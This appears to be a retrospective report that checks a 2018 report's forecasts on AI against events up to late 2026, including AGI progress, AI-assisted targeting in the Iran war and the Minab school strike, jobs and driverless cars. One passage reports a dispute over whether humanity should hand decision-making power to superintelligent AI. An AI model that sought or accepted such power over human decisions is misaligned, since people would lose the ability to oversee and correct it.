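| AGI would take "decades, or perhaps centuries" | Parakilas and Bryce | Not yet due |
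| AGI requires a better understanding of cognition | Executive summary | Not yet due |
| AI would stay "somewhat mundane" | Executive summary | Failed |
| Machine learning was "evolutionary and not revolutionary" | Cummings | Failed |
| Armed forces might lease AI from technology companies | Cummings | Held |
| Target selection by machines was "several years away" | Cummings | Held |
| Autonomy might make armed forces "only marginally more capable" | Parakilas and Bryce | Held in part |
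| Poor interfaces could have "serious consequences" | Bryce and Parakilas | Held |
| People would keep making the top-level decisions | Parakilas and Bryce | Held |
| Jobs would change more than vanish | Cukier | Not yet due |
| Wages might suffer | Cukier | Not yet due |
| The balance of economic power would stay much the same | Cukier | Not yet due |
| Driverless cars were "on the verge" of going on sale worldwide | Cummings | Held in part |
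| Driverless taxis and trucks by about 2020 were "unrealistic" | Cukier | Held |
| AI would overcome three limits on protecting people | Roff | Too vague to test |
| EMBERS forecast events with 94 per cent accuracy | Roff | Too vague to test |
| Software would read text for meaning, not just count words | Roff | Held |
| Refugees' biometric data could serve political oppression | Roff | Held in part |

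### Capability

The two decades do not end until 2038, so nobody can yet say that Parakilas and Bryce were wrong about AGI, but "centuries" already looks far too long. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

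The 2018 report uses "AGI" to mean AI that matches people at every task, and models still do some ordinary work badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

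Forecasts still differ by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Of the two dates, only Erdil's is even barely compatible with "decades".

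The reasons for expecting a long wait for AGI have held up less well than the forecast date. According to the executive summary, AGI would need progress in hardware, software and "even our understanding of what cognition actually is". Parakilas and Bryce illustrated the limits of machines with a computer that could not recognise a cat whose face was hidden, citing a 2012 paper. AI has since advanced from recognising cats to work on the Riemann hypothesis without any settled theory of cognition. The remaining progress to AGI might still require one, so this claim cannot yet be settled either, but it now looks doubtful.

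The executive summary's forecast that AI would "very likely" stay mundane for the foreseeable future has proved wrong. The phrase "evolutionary and not revolutionary" has too, if it was meant as a forecast. Cummings was describing the tools of the time, which found patterns that people had to tune and interpret. She also thought progress towards machine expertise was slow.

Cummings's link between difficulty and uncertainty has held up better. A mathematical proof has fixed rules, and a computer can check every step, whereas in a war the facts are in doubt. She expected it to be "many years" before AI approached human intelligence in such uncertain conditions, and the war in Iran mostly supports that forecast.

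### Leased software and machine-picked targets

Cummings was right that armed forces might come to depend on leased AI, but wrong about which companies would supply it. The Pentagon launched Project Maven, its AI targeting programme, in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!.

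Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The system uses Claude to scan and summarise documents. When the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

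Cummings did not foresee that a supplier would set conditions on the use of its AI. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its AI out of autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of US citizens, according to RTÉ. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company. On 4 March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation the US had never before applied to an American company, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The phase-out was to take six months, so the Pentagon was still using the company's software in a war.

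Her other military forecast was that letting a machine decide whether a particular target meets the criteria for an attack was "several years away". That phrase sets no upper limit, so the forecast is easy to meet, but eight years later people still formally make the decision. Maven comes close to making it. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic denied that it drew up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*.

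Drone makers in Ukraine have found the same limits. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian developer's view that the strike on an Iranian school showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In what appears to be the same article, Air Force Times quotes the developer, Matviyuk, as saying that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then.

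Parakilas and Bryce suggested that autonomous systems might make armed forces "only marginally more capable" in the near term. The Iran war is only indirect evidence on this, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Maven clearly let the US strike faster, but nine months later Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers, and by July the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

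### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Iran's figure is at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so every account of the cause relies on leaks and interviews.

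Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed human error. The site had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Analysts failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, or missed public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have found the school.

In a second account, old databases were to blame. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. An optional check on the underlying intelligence might have caught the error,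 but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

In the third account, AI is more to blame. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus nonetheless believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

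All three accounts start with a stale record that nobody corrected, but they disagree about whether the speed of the software prevented a check that people would otherwise have made. The earlier reviews count against that explanation, because analysts with years to spare had missed the error too. Armed forces can also make such mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But reviewing 1,000 targets in a day leaves very little time for each, and when a system recommends a site, the reviewer has a reason to trust the recommendation.

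Bryce and Parakilas's warning about human–machine interfaces has held up, although the failure in Minab differed somewhat from the one they described. In their Tesla example, the driver did not supervise the machine, whereas in Minab a person spotted the mistake but the correction never reached the system that needed it. Their account of treaty monitoring assumes that such corrections reach the system.

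Chatham House's 2018 report raised the concern that responsibility could "slip through the cracks" between people and machines. A US military spokesperson has since said that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can work out whether the software makes mistakes more or less common. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said the biggest risk is that nobody checks the software's answer afterwards.

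US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World reported in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could fix the problem that Albergotti's sources described, or make it worse if analysts trust the new check as readily as they trusted the old list. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

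### Who makes the decisions

Parakilas and Bryce assumed that AI "will not replace humans at the top level of decision-making" but would change what those humans see. This is probably their best forecast. Trump ordered the attack on Iran, and under US doctrine commanders decide which targets to strike, but Maven selects and ranks much of what those commanders look at. Two weeks into the war, Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders "cut through the noise", which is close to what Parakilas and Bryce had in mind.

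The boundary is less secure than the report suggested. Chupilkin's experiment shows that a government could easily ask a language model for advice on military intervention, though not that any government has done so.

In 2018 Parakilas and Bryce treated the question of whether people should ever hand such decisions over to AI as speculation about a very different world. By November 2026 AI leaders were arguing about it in public. Axios (November 2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek (November 2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called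 it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its story.

### Jobs, wages and driverless cars

Cukier worried more about pay than about jobs. He pointed out that the number of paralegals and law clerks in the US had grown faster than the workforce since 2000, even as law firms bought software to do part of these employees' work.

Early evidence suggests that Cukier may have had the order wrong, at least for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer of them, not by paying them less. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Students seem to have noticed, as undergraduate enrolment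 in US computing programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026). This evidence doesn't settle either forecast, since Cukier gave no date and the report's horizon has years to run.

The deadlines for some of the estimates Cukier quoted have passed. Bank of America Merrill Lynch expected robotics and AI to have an annual "impact value" of $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025. The top of that range is more than the US economy produces in a year. No statistical office measures "impact value", so the estimate is too vague to test. Cukier also had doubts about these figures, which he called "eye-watering".

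Kai-Fu Lee's warning about dependence on the US and China, which Cukier rejected, has some support, because the best models come from very few places. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked models from three American companies first, second and third. Chinese developers are close behind in some areas. In early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's new Ergo model on two coding tests (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). This concentration supports Lee's premise more than Cukier's. It doesn't settle the forecast, because Cukier's argument depended on how quickly countries adopt AI, and a country can gain a good deal by using models it didn't build.

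Cummings wrote that industry was "on the verge of commercializing driverless cars around the world", while Cukier thought industry estimates of around 2020 for driverless taxis and trucks were unrealistic. Cukier was right about 2020. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides in several US cities, so Cummings was right that driverless cars would be commercialized but too optimistic about how soon and how widely.

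Two companies that Cummings had cited as evidence of the industry's momentum did badly. Albergotti recalled that Uber's autonomous driving programme shut down after a single accident, and that General Motors' Cruise ended its robotaxi service in San Francisco after another. Albergotti still thought that self-driving cars were more cautious than human drivers and had far fewer fatal accidents. If so, both technology and the public's low tolerance for accidents have held them back, and Cummings's chapter hardly considers the latter.

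### Human security

Roff's broadest forecast, that AI would overcome her three constraints, is too vague to test because it gives no measure of success. Minab is at least a warning that having information is not enough, since an analyst's knowledge of the school went unused.

Roff's figure for EMBERS has a similar problem, because a single accuracy rate doesn't separate missed events from false alarms. The project's technical paper, *"Beating the news" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2014), reports several separate measures. The task it describes, forecasting civil unrest in 10 Latin American countries, is also narrower than Roff's comparison suggests. She compared it with political scientists' attempts to predict and explain war, which is rarer and gives a system far fewer cases to learn from.

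Roff was more accurate about how such systems would develop. She expected researchers and officials to use software that understands text rather than just counting words. At the time, a leading Google DeepMind system could answer about 64 per cent of questions about a document. By 2026, Claude was turning intelligence reports into plain language for US officers, according to Vision of Humanity. The forecast was right, although Roff had hoped for early warning of humanitarian crises and the clearest example is a targeting system.

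The 2018 report's warning about refugees' fingerprints has partly held up. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported, in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent*, that the UN refugee agency had collected personal data from Rohingya refugees and shared it with Bangladesh. Bangladesh then passed it to the government of Myanmar, which had driven the refugees out, to check who might return. The agency disputed the claim that it had not obtained proper consent. The case doesn't show that Myanmar used the data to persecute anyone.
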